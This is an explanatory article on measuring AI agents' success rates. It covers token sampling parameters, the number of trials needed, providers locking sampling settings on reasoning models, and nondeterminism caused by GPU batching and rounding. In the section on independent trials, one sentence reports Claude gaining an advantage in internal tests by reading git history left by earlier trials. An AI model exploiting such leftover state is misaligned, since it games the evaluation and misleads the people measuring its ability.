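# How many trials a reliable success rate needs when a reasoning model's sampling settings are fixed

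## Sampling, trials and success rates

An AI agent's success rate on a task is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The agent's language model generates text by random sampling, so the same agent can solve a task once and fail it an hour later. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the rate by repeating the task many times and counting the successes, and the resulting estimate is also subject to chance. With older models, evaluators could reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature. Several leading reasoning models no longer let users change it, so evaluators have to rely on repeated trials. The number of trials they need depends on what they want to know, and they can work it out with fairly elementary probability.

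### How a model draws a token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Then the model computes fresh scores for the next position. If token i has score s_i and the temperature is T, then

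P(token i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

At temperature T, the probability of a token is proportional to exp(score / T). Dividing by the sum of these values over the whole vocabulary only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Effect of Temperature*, New York University's guide for its programmers, uses the unfinished sentence "The sun is shining and the sky is" as a test. The scores below are for a hypothetical vocabulary of three tokens.

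| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| clear | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| green | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At T = 1, "blue" is about 2.7 times as likely as "clear". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 7.4, while raising it flattens the distribution. According to NYU, a real model at a temperature of 2.0 may complete the sentence with "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today", while at 0.1 "blue" is probably the only answer a user will get.

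The formula can't be used at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score, so at a temperature of 0 software skips the draw and always takes that token. In principle the same request then gives the same text, but small numerical differences in the computation can still change which token scores highest.

Two further settings, top_k and top_p, remove tokens from the draw. With top_k, the software keeps only the k most probable tokens. With top_p, it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases it then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the example at T = 1, a top_k of 2 removes "green" and leaves "blue" at 73% and "clear" at 27%. A top_p of 0.8 has the same effect, since "blue" alone reaches only 66.5%. At T = 0.5, a top_k of 2 still leaves two tokens, but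 "blue" alone passes the top_p threshold of 0.8, so the draw always gives "blue" even though the temperature is not 0.

Samplers cut off unlikely tokens because a model's vocabulary has a very long tail of them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top_p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after comparing what GPT-2 wrote under different rules. The text got stuck in repetitive loops when they searched for the most probable output, and drifted into gibberish when they sampled from the full distribution. They blamed the gibberish on tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. They preferred top_p to top_k because the number of sensible next tokens varies from one to about a thousand, so any fixed k will be too large or too small in some places.

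Temperature, top_p and top_k are the sampling parameters. They shape the draw, and short of the extreme settings they do not remove it.

### What reasoning models and agents add

The table above would cover nearly everything about sampling an answer that was one token long. But a reasoning model also generates reasoning tokens before and between its visible outputs, working through the problem in text that the user may never see. OpenAI says one response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Its API also has a reasoning effort setting, which guides how much the model thinks. This setting affects how many tokens the model draws, but doesn't set the temperature, top_p or top_k of any draw.

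Each of these draws depends on all the earlier ones, because the model computes its scores from the whole text so far. Suppose the top token had a probability of 99.9% at every step, far higher than in the sky example. The chance that 5,000 draws would all produce the top token would be 0.999 to the power 5,000, or about 0.7%, so two long responses to the same request will almost never match word for word.

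An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop through which the model acts on an environment. The model receives the conversation so far and generates a response, which may contain a tool call, such as a search through some files. The scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model responds again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such sequence, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug in an astronomy library in 31 rounds. The model planned in the first round, was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the bug by the tenth, was running tests in the 23rd, and summarised the fix in the last. That length seems ordinary, since the 60,000 attempts at coding tasks collected in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) contained 1.88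 million tool calls, or about 31 per attempt.

The environment makes an early difference between two attempts matter more. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that once a single token differs, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too. If that token is in a search command, the command returns different files, and the model then works from different material. Token use can also vary widely between attempts. When Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of 500 coding problems four times, the attempt that used the most tokens on a problem typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in some cases up to 30 times as many.

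The outcome doesn't necessarily vary as much as the text. Many different texts can fix the same bug, and an agent may take a new path in every trial and still succeed. The length or variety of those paths doesn't show how often it succeeds.

### Tasks, trials and runs

A task is one problem or scenario together with a rule for judging success. A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start. These definitions roughly follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers. A run is one pass over a whole set of tasks, with one trial on each. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, uses the word this way in reporting on five runs over its full dataset. Many other papers use "run" for a single trial, or call the trial a sample or an attempt.

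An agent's success rate depends on the rule for judging success. Anthropic distinguishes between what an agent reports and what it has done. A booking agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of office workflows, applies a strict rule of this kind. The final state of the database must match the expected state exactly, with no extra changes, and a trial that ends because of an API error counts as a failure. The resulting success rate therefore reflects both the agent and the infrastructure it runs on.

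### A trial as the toss of a coin

The standard model treats each trial as a coin toss. For a given agent, task and grading rule, a trial succeeds with some probability p, called the success rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p is a fixed number that the evaluator does not know. Repeating a trial can change the outcome but not p. The evaluator estimates p by the share of trials that succeeded.

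Even a 31-round attempt to fix a bug can be treated as a coin toss, because only the final outcome, success or failure, is counted. Everything that varies within a trial (the token draws, numerical noise, a slow website, a simulated customer who phrases a complaint differently) affects p, the probability of success. The draws within one trial depend heavily on one another, but this doesn't invalidate the coin-toss model.

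The statistical model requires that p stays the same from trial to trial and that the trials do not influence each other. If the provider swaps the AI model behind a name halfway through, the results combine the success rates of two models. Anthropic gives examples of trials that were not independent. Leftover files or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together, and in some internal tests Claude gained an advantage by looking through the git history (the record of changes to the code) that earlier trials had left behind. Ten failures caused by the same full disk are closer to one observation than to ten. This is why the definition of a trial includes a "fresh start".

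For many tasks, the success probability p is well away from both 0 and 1. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In each of its six combinations of model and setting, between 11 and 19 tasks passed on some attempts and failed on others. A task that passed all eight times may still have a p below 1, since a task with p = 0.9 would pass eight independent attempts 43% of the time.

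The success rate observed in a set of trials can differ from the true rate, p, by chance. If p is exactly 0.5 and an evaluator runs 10 trials, 1,024 sequences of successes and failures are equally likely, and only 252 of them (about 25%) contain exactly five successes.

| Successes in 10 trials | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% |
| 4 or 6 | 41.0% |
| 3 or 7 | 23.4% |
| 2 or 8 | 8.8% |
| 1 or 9 | 2.0% |
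| 0 or 10 | 0.2% |

So the evaluator gets the right answer, five successes in ten trials, about a quarter of the time. About a third of the time, the count is 3 or lower, or 7 or higher, and the estimate is off by at least 20 percentage points. It is off by 30 points or more about one time in nine. Comparisons are less reliable, because two estimates can be off in opposite directions. If two evaluators each run 10 trials of this agent on this task, there is a 26% chance that their success rates differ by 30 points or more, and one of them might well conclude that the other had tested a different agent.

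An evaluator sees only a count, say 7 successes in 10 trials, and has to estimate the true success rate, p, from it. A p of 0.7 fits that count best, but a p of 0.5 would produce it 12% of the time and a p of 0.9 would produce it 6% of the time, so neither can be ruled out. Interval formulas give a range of plausible values for p, and more trials narrow that range.

### Two questions behind "how many trials?"

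So far we have considered only one task. Often the evaluator wants to know something broader, such as whether the agent can fix bugs in general, and the bug being tested is only an example. "How many trials?" can then mean how many trials are needed to estimate how often the agent succeeds on this task, or how much testing is needed to estimate how well it does on tasks of this kind, including ones nobody has tried.

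An example from Milletarì and Kundu shows how much an agent's success rate on one task can differ from its success rate over all its work. The agent has two tasks. It succeeds with probability 0.2 on the first, which makes up three quarters of its work, and with probability 0.8 on the second, which makes up the rest. Its overall probability of success is therefore 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A thousand trials on the first task alone would give a precise estimate of the 0.2 but not of the 0.35. If both tasks were tested equally often, the average would converge on 0.5, which is also wrong because the tasks don't make up equal shares of the work.

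The same distinction applies to a whole benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the larger universe of similar questions. With enough repeated trials, an evaluator can estimate benchmark accuracy to any desired precision. Generalized accuracy remains uncertain even if the evaluator knows every p in the benchmark exactly, because other questions would have had other values. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence that they differ on similar questions in general remains weak.

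The same average score can come from different patterns of success. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the publication, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models scored about the same, roughly 83%. One set asks about small tables of data and the other about whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table questions than on the logic questions, and the table questions varied more in difficulty. In the extreme version of the table pattern, the models always answer the same 83% of the questions correctly and always fail the rest, so a second trial on the same question adds no information. In the extreme version of the logic pattern, they have an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, so a second trial on the same question is as informative as a trial on a new one.

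Real sets of tasks fall somewhere in between, so an evaluator with 100 trials has to choose how to divide them among tasks. Running all 100 on one task gives a decent estimate of that task's p. Running one trial on each of 100 tasks gives far more information about tasks of that kind, but only one pass-or-fail result for each task.

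## What providers let the caller set

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let callers set the temperature to 0 on many of their reasoning models. With that setting, a second trial on a task would repeat the first much more closely, and most of the 100 trials could go to new tasks. The three companies removed the option at different times, and their APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model) respond differently to requests that still contain the old settings.

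### The rules, provider by provider

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with temperature, top_p and n (the number of responses per request) all fixed at 1. OpenAI later let callers set temperature and top_p, but only with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts temperature, top_p and logprobs (which requests the probability of each output token) only at its default reasoning effort, "none". Requests that include any of these fields fail at higher efforts, and they always fail with the original GPT-5.

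GPT-6.2 removes that choice too. Both versions, Astra and Sol, reject an effort of "none", according to OpenAI's reasoning guide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature, top_p and the log-probability fields as unsupported and advises developers to omit them. Developers who used "none" or "minimal" should switch to "low".

Anthropic let callers change the settings for longer. Callers of Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models could choose any temperature from 0 to 1. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, a request with a non-default temperature, top_p or top_k has returned an error, and the same rule applies to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's reference for its Ruby library gives the exact limits for every model released after Opus 4.6, which would include the current Opus 5.5. To keep old code working, the API still accepts a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of at least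 0.99, but it rejects any value of top_k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a model launched on September 1, 2026, lists almost the same limits, except that a request can't contain both temperature and top_p. For the November models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells callers to omit all three settings.

Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, a Japanese guide to generation parameters, includes a sample request to Gemini 3.5 Flash that sets temperature to 0, top_p to 0.95 and top_k to 20, and includes a seed. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which became generally available on July 21, 2026, ignore custom values for temperature, top_p and top_k instead of rejecting them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Later generations will return an error, according to a post about Google's migration guide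 on Vincent Schmalbach's blog. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 (Google, 2026), so Gemini 4 will probably either ignore callers' settings or reject them.

For an evaluator, a setting that the API ignores is worse than one it rejects. Someone who sends a temperature of 0 to Gemini 3.6 Flash gets ordinary answers back, and may then publish results "at temperature 0" that the model produced at some other setting. Intermediaries can cause the same mistake. Anthropic's API rejects a temperature of 0 for Claude Sonnet 5, but OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the parameter is ignored, so the request succeeds without it. Client software can also drop settings. TanStack, which publishes a programming library for calling models, warns that sampling options placed where its older versions expected them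 now "do nothing at runtime". A quick check is to send the same short creative prompt twenty times at temperature 0. If the answers vary widely, something along the way has probably dropped the setting.

It is unclear whether xAI's Grok uses sampling settings from the caller. TanStack's library has sampling options for Grok, but a field in a client library doesn't prove that the model uses the value. Most of Anthropic's own libraries, for example, still define a temperature field that the API rejects.

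Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the caller the most control. An evaluator who runs one on their own hardware controls the whole sampler and can read every probability. If a company hosts the model instead, the options depend on that company. EmpirioLabs' *gemma 4 26b a4b* lists temperatures from 0 to 2 and a default top_p of 0.95 for Google's open model Gemma 4. Defaults are worth checking even when an evaluator doesn't plan to change them, because they may differ between hosts of the same model. According to OpenRouter's *Parameters*, the service uses a temperature of 1.0 if the caller doesn't set one.

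| Model | Rule for the sampling parameters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (September 2024) | Temperature and top_p fixed at 1 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4, effort "none" | Caller can set temperature and top_p, and request log probabilities |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4, any higher effort | Error |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unsupported, as are log probabilities |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | Caller can set all three |
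| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and later | Error for non-default values |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Caller could set all three, and a seed |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 (October 2026) | Probably ignored or rejected |
| Grok | Client libraries have the fields; unclear whether current models use them |
| Gemma 4, hosted by EmpirioLabs | Caller can set temperature and top_p |
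| Open-weight model on own hardware | Caller controls everything |

### What the caller loses

The most obvious loss is the ability to make outputs more alike. In the earlier example about the colour of the sky, two requests would produce the same next word 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, 77% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0, apart from numerical noise. The difference compounds over thousands of tokens.

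A low temperature makes the results of repeated trials more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. An agent that succeeds in 70% of trials at a temperature of 1 might succeed in nearly all or nearly none of them at 0, depending on whether the most likely tokens lead to success. Running one trial per task at temperature 0 gives an evaluator a repeatable score for the agent at that setting, but the finished product may use a different one.

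A seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, offered a different kind of repeatability. Given the same seed and the same token probabilities, the sampler makes the same draws, so an evaluator can replay a failed trial without lowering the temperature. This never worked as well for agents, because a website or a simulated customer may respond differently the second time. The parameters that Anthropic lists for a Claude request include neither a seed nor log probabilities, so Claude users haven't lost either option.

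Log probabilities were in principle the most valuable of the three, because they could replace repeated trials altogether. The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability with which the model would choose it. Adding up the values for every token in an output gives the log probability of that exact output:

log P(output) = Σ_j log P(token j | prompt and tokens 1 to j − 1)

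On a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single letter, one request is enough to find the success rate if it returns the log probability of the correct letter. If that log probability is −0.357, the success rate is e^(−0.357), or 0.70. An evaluator who instead made 10 requests and counted the correct answers would get between 5 and 9 about 92% of the time.

The shortcut fails for a reasoning model, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning that came before it. The success rate is an average over every reasoning text r that the model might generate:

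P(correct) = Σ_r P(r) × P(correct | r)

Suppose that in 70% of responses, the model's reasoning leads it to give the right answer with probability 0.99. In the other 30%, that probability is only 0.02. The success rate is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. A caller who could see the right answer's probability at the end of one response would see either 0.99 or 0.02, and learn little more than whether that one answer was right. To estimate the overall success rate, the caller would still have to repeat the request many times. Evaluators of reasoning models therefore lose less from OpenAI's removal of log probabilities than they might expect. Evaluators of agents lose even less, because an agent's success also depends on what its tools return.

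Callers also no longer know what the sampling settings are unless the provider states them, as OpenAI did for o1. An API that accepts only a temperature of 1.0, or that ignores the field, doesn't reveal what the sampler does. Anthropic's API accepts a top_p of either 0.99 or 1, and neither value necessarily describes the actual sampler. A provider could use one temperature for the reasoning and another for the visible answer, or change both without notice. An evaluator would see only a shift in the success rate, and would probably attribute it to the model having become better or worse.

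Requests that use the same model name may reach different models over time. Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash on October 8, 2026, and now sends requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The coin-toss model assumes a constant success probability p, so spreading trials over several months is riskier than running the same number in a week.

### What the caller can still change

Reasoning effort is the main control that remains. Anthropic has five levels and OpenAI has seven, from "none" to "max", though each OpenAI model supports only some of them. A higher level can make outcomes more consistent by raising the success rate, although it doesn't make any single draw less random. Two trials of an agent with a success rate of 0.7 have the same outcome 58% of the time. If more thinking raises the rate to 0.95, they match about 90% of the time.

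The same effort level can mean different things for different models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Defaults differ too. Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium" and Fable 5.2 to "high", so an evaluator who compares them without setting the effort is comparing different effort levels as well as different models. Effort can also affect whether the evaluator is testing one agent or several. At the higher levels in a coding product, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2 start subagents, which are agents that work under the first, to review its own work. Fable 5.1 hadn't done this on the same tasks.

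Callers can also limit the length of a response, and a tight limit can turn successes into failures. Reasoning tokens count towards the limit, so a model may reach it before writing any visible text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when developers start experimenting. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. A trial that stops at the limit counts as a failure of the whole setup, even if the model was close to a correct answer.

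OpenAI also offers a pro mode for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, in which the system does more model work before giving a final answer and the caller pays for all of it. The caller sets effort separately, so pro mode can be combined with medium effort, for instance. OpenAI said an earlier model, GPT-5.4-pro, used more compute "to think longer and provide more consistent answers". An evaluator can't assume that a success rate measured in one mode holds in the other.

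That leaves the prompt, which Anthropic recommends as the way to guide its newer models. A prompt can ask for a fixed format or a particular method, which may remove some of the variation. But it can't set the randomness directly, and models don't always follow it. In Anthropic's tests, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from thinking, but didn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Callers also can no longer use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. Anthropic's documentation still has an example in which a request ends with "The best answer is (", so that the model only needs to supply a letter, but the current models return an error for such requests.

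Some evaluators may be tempted to reduce the variation themselves, by sending each request several times and taking the most common answer. For a question with two possible answers, the effect of such majority voting is easy to calculate:

| Success rate of one request | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Voting makes the results steadier by pushing the success rate towards 0 or 1. When there are two possible answers, voting over 25 requests raises a 60% success rate to 85% and lowers a 40% success rate to 15%. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. The 85% is a true success rate for a system that makes 25 requests per question, but it would mislead anyone who plans to make only one request.

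If the product will use voting, the evaluator should test it with voting and count each majority result as one trial. With a majority of 5, a hundred requests give only 20 trials. Voting also works only when a program can compare the answers. Five agents that repair the same bug may write five different patches, so no patch gets more than one vote.

### Do fixed settings harm evaluation?

The providers have given few reasons for the change. Google gave the clearest in its November 2025 developer guide to Gemini 3. Callers could still change the temperature then, but Google recommended leaving it at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on difficult mathematics and reasoning. The warning fits the repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2. It justifies discouraging low temperatures, but not obviously forbidding them. OpenAI's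 and Anthropic's migration guides point developers to effort and prompting without explaining why callers can no longer use the old settings.

Many developers were unhappy with these changes. A user who posted *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* on a programming forum in April 2026 complained that Anthropic had made the change without a transition period, and asked what could replace temperature 0 for nearly deterministic output. A longer protest, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, appeared on Google's developer forum after the Gemini change. Its anonymous author wanted repeatable outputs for automated software tests and for programs that extract data from text. The author also argued that researchers need to state exact settings so that others can replicate their work, and that safety researchers need to vary the temperature to find where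 a model's safe behaviour breaks down. Another user replied that a Google developer had suggested writing better prompts, and called this absurd because temperature does something that prompts and reasoning don't.

The author was wrong to call Gemini the only major API without these controls. The post lists Claude Opus 4.8 as offering full control over sampling, but Anthropic had removed that control one version earlier. The mistake doesn't affect the complaints about testing and research.

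On the other hand, one can argue that an evaluation should measure what users get. If nobody outside the company can change the temperature, the success rate at the company's setting is the one that matters, and a score at temperature 0 would describe a version of the product that users can't run. Fixed settings also prevent two evaluators from getting different scores because one chose a temperature of 0 and the other chose 0.7.

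I think this argument is right about success rates and wrong about some of the other uses.

Developers could once check whether a one-line prompt change had broken anything by comparing two outputs at temperature 0. Now they have to compare two success rates, which requires repeated trials of each prompt. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a 20,000-token response costs 80 cents, so a test with 20 trials before the change and 20 after it costs $32. Safety researchers' results at one hidden setting apply to the product as it is today, and can't show how the model would behave if the provider changed that setting.

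The protesters, though, overrate temperature 0, which the forum author describes as a way to get perfectly reproducible outputs. Anthropic says in its migration advice that the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs", and its API reference, *Create a Message*, has a similar warning for the older models that still accept it.

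## Why identical requests differ even without sampling

Bringing back temperature 0 would not make the providers' APIs repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model wrote 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

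With no random draw, the scores must have differed between requests. They differed because computers round numbers and servers process many requests together.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4, whose exact total is 1008. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1000 gives 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

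Language models commonly run in a number format called BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, or a little less than three decimal ones. Extra digits make rounding errors smaller but don't remove them. Thinking Machines Lab used Python, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, to add the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the program produced 102 different totals.

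Computing the scores for one token takes billions of additions, which the server divides among the cores of its graphics processors (GPUs). To save time, the server also processes requests from many users together in a batch. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to compute one request's whole sum by itself. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a single sum into pieces, give each piece to a different core, and then add the subtotals. Splitting the sum changes the order in which the same numbers are added. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is, which the caller can't see or control.

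Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's answer to a request can depend on the other users' requests that the server processes with it. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, but computing one row alone gave a different result from computing it along with 2,047 others. The lab therefore rejects, for language models, the popular explanation that sums vary at random because a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same answers both times.

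Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that the software also chooses between several programs for the same operation, partly by the number of tokens in the batch, and that these programs can round differently. The order of addition also changes if the server already has part of the prompt in its cache. When they changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used piece of model-serving software, the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, again without random sampling.

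Most of these rounding differences have no effect, because the best token is usually well ahead of the next. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question and preceding text, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0, the software therefore chose "know" the first time and "have" the second. The lead of "know" in the model's scores had shrunk by about 0.125, which is the smallest step BF16 can represent for numbers between 16 and 32. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding could have caused the switch.

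One different token affects the scores of all later tokens, just as it does when a random draw causes the difference. The Feynman answers split into only two groups at token 103, so further near-ties must have produced the rest of the 80 versions. Reasoning models are affected more because they write thousands of tokens, so they reach more near-ties and have more text left after the first split.

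### How much the results change

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the effect on models hosted by other companies: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral 8x7B. They ran each model ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with a temperature of 0, a top_p of 1 and a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher than its worst. When the prompt included a few solved examples, how closely GPT-4o's runs agreed depended on the subject.

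| Question set | Questions with the same answer in all ten runs | Questions with the same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. "Best possible" counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and "worst possible" only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college mathematics, the two figures were 75% and 3%, so on 72% of the questions it was right in some runs and wrong in others. No single run necessarily scored as high as 75% or as low as 3%.

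Atil and colleagues couldn't inspect the providers' servers, but they guessed that answers varied because the providers process different users' requests together. In support of this, the smaller Llama model gave repeatable answers when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations. They also found that longer answers tended to be less stable.

Yuan and colleagues, who controlled the hardware, tested two small reasoning models and two ordinary models of similar size at temperature 0. They used 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They then repeated the tests with two more precise number formats, FP16 and FP32, which keep 11 and 24 significant binary digits. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

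| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The 9.2-point variation looks worse than it is because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point. But in BF16, the text of its answers diverged somewhere on more than 90% of those 500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 nearly eliminates this divergence, though it doubles the memory and time a model needs. The four models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading models is uncertain.

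Yuan and colleagues attributed the differences to the order in which GPU threads run, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware, so their measurements fit the batching explanation at least as well.

Rounding matters much less when the model samples at a fixed temperature. A tiny change in the scores barely changes the probabilities, and the random draws already make trials differ. Yuan and colleagues tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7, with 16 attempts at each of the 30 competition problems. In BF16, average accuracy varied across six setups with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points, which they attributed largely to limited precision. But chance alone can give an average over 480 attempts a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 attempts per problem, the largest standard deviation in BF16 was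 0.9 points, and chance alone can produce up to 1.1. Rounding therefore seems to be another source of randomness that changes the outcomes of individual trials but leaves the success rate p about the same.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of seven current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each accessed through two services. Each of the 70 prompts asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a particular requirement, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two days. None of the 14 model-service combinations returned the same text every time, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one prompt.

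Much of that was ordinary sampling, because eight of the combinations rejected a temperature of 0 and the four from Google ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 without reasoning. Within one day, through Anthropic's API, its text varied on 31 of the 70 prompts and its verdict varied on four. Through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, its text varied on two prompts and its verdict on none. Suzuki requested the same version with the same settings from both services, so the difference probably came from how the two companies served the model.

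Suzuki repeated the test at the lowest reasoning setting for the eight combinations that allowed it, and the verdicts became less stable in seven of them. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the number of prompts on which the verdict changed rose from 14 to 42 of the 70. A shorter text has fewer places to diverge, but with less reasoning the model may also favor one answer less strongly.

### Fixing the order of addition

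The remedy that He and Thinking Machines Lab proposed is called batch invariance. They rewrote the kernels, the small GPU programs that each carry out one operation, so that each one adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Suppose the software has to add 1,000 numbers. A standard kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free, and into a different number when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel always cuts pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232, so the split depends only on the length of the request. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

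Suzuki tested the remedy on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, running on a single GPU. Suzuki sent the 70 prompts from eight senders at once, first with batch invariance and then without it, and changed nothing else about the server. With batch invariance, all 350 outputs matched, byte for byte, the outputs from sending one request at a time. Without it, the text varied on 58 prompts and the verdict on five.

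Batch invariance makes a server slower, though estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Suzuki's run took 18% longer. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, then 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the kernels. Xin and colleagues measured the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program, at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Newer methods slow the server less. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels and fixed only the choices between them, for a slowdown of 4% to 17%. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%.

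As of December 2026, no major provider appears to offer batch-invariant inference through its API, possibly because of the slowdown. In one test in *LLM-42* (January 2026), only one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. The faster methods from November weaken that argument, but they would still slow every user's requests slightly for a property that most users don't need.

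A caller can't add batch invariance, because the kernels run on the provider's machines and an API request contains only text and a few settings. Sending requests one at a time doesn't help, because the provider still batches them with other people's. Even if a provider adopted batch invariance, a model that samples at a fixed temperature would still give varying answers unless the caller could also set the seed. The GPU model and the serving software's scheduling settings would also have to stay the same, since Suzuki's outputs changed with each.

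Evaluators who run an open-weight model themselves can run 20 trials with 20 different seeds and publish the seeds, so that anyone with the same GPU model and software can reproduce the model's outputs in each trial exactly. Repeating one seed 20 times would produce the same trial 20 times and provide almost no information about the success rate.

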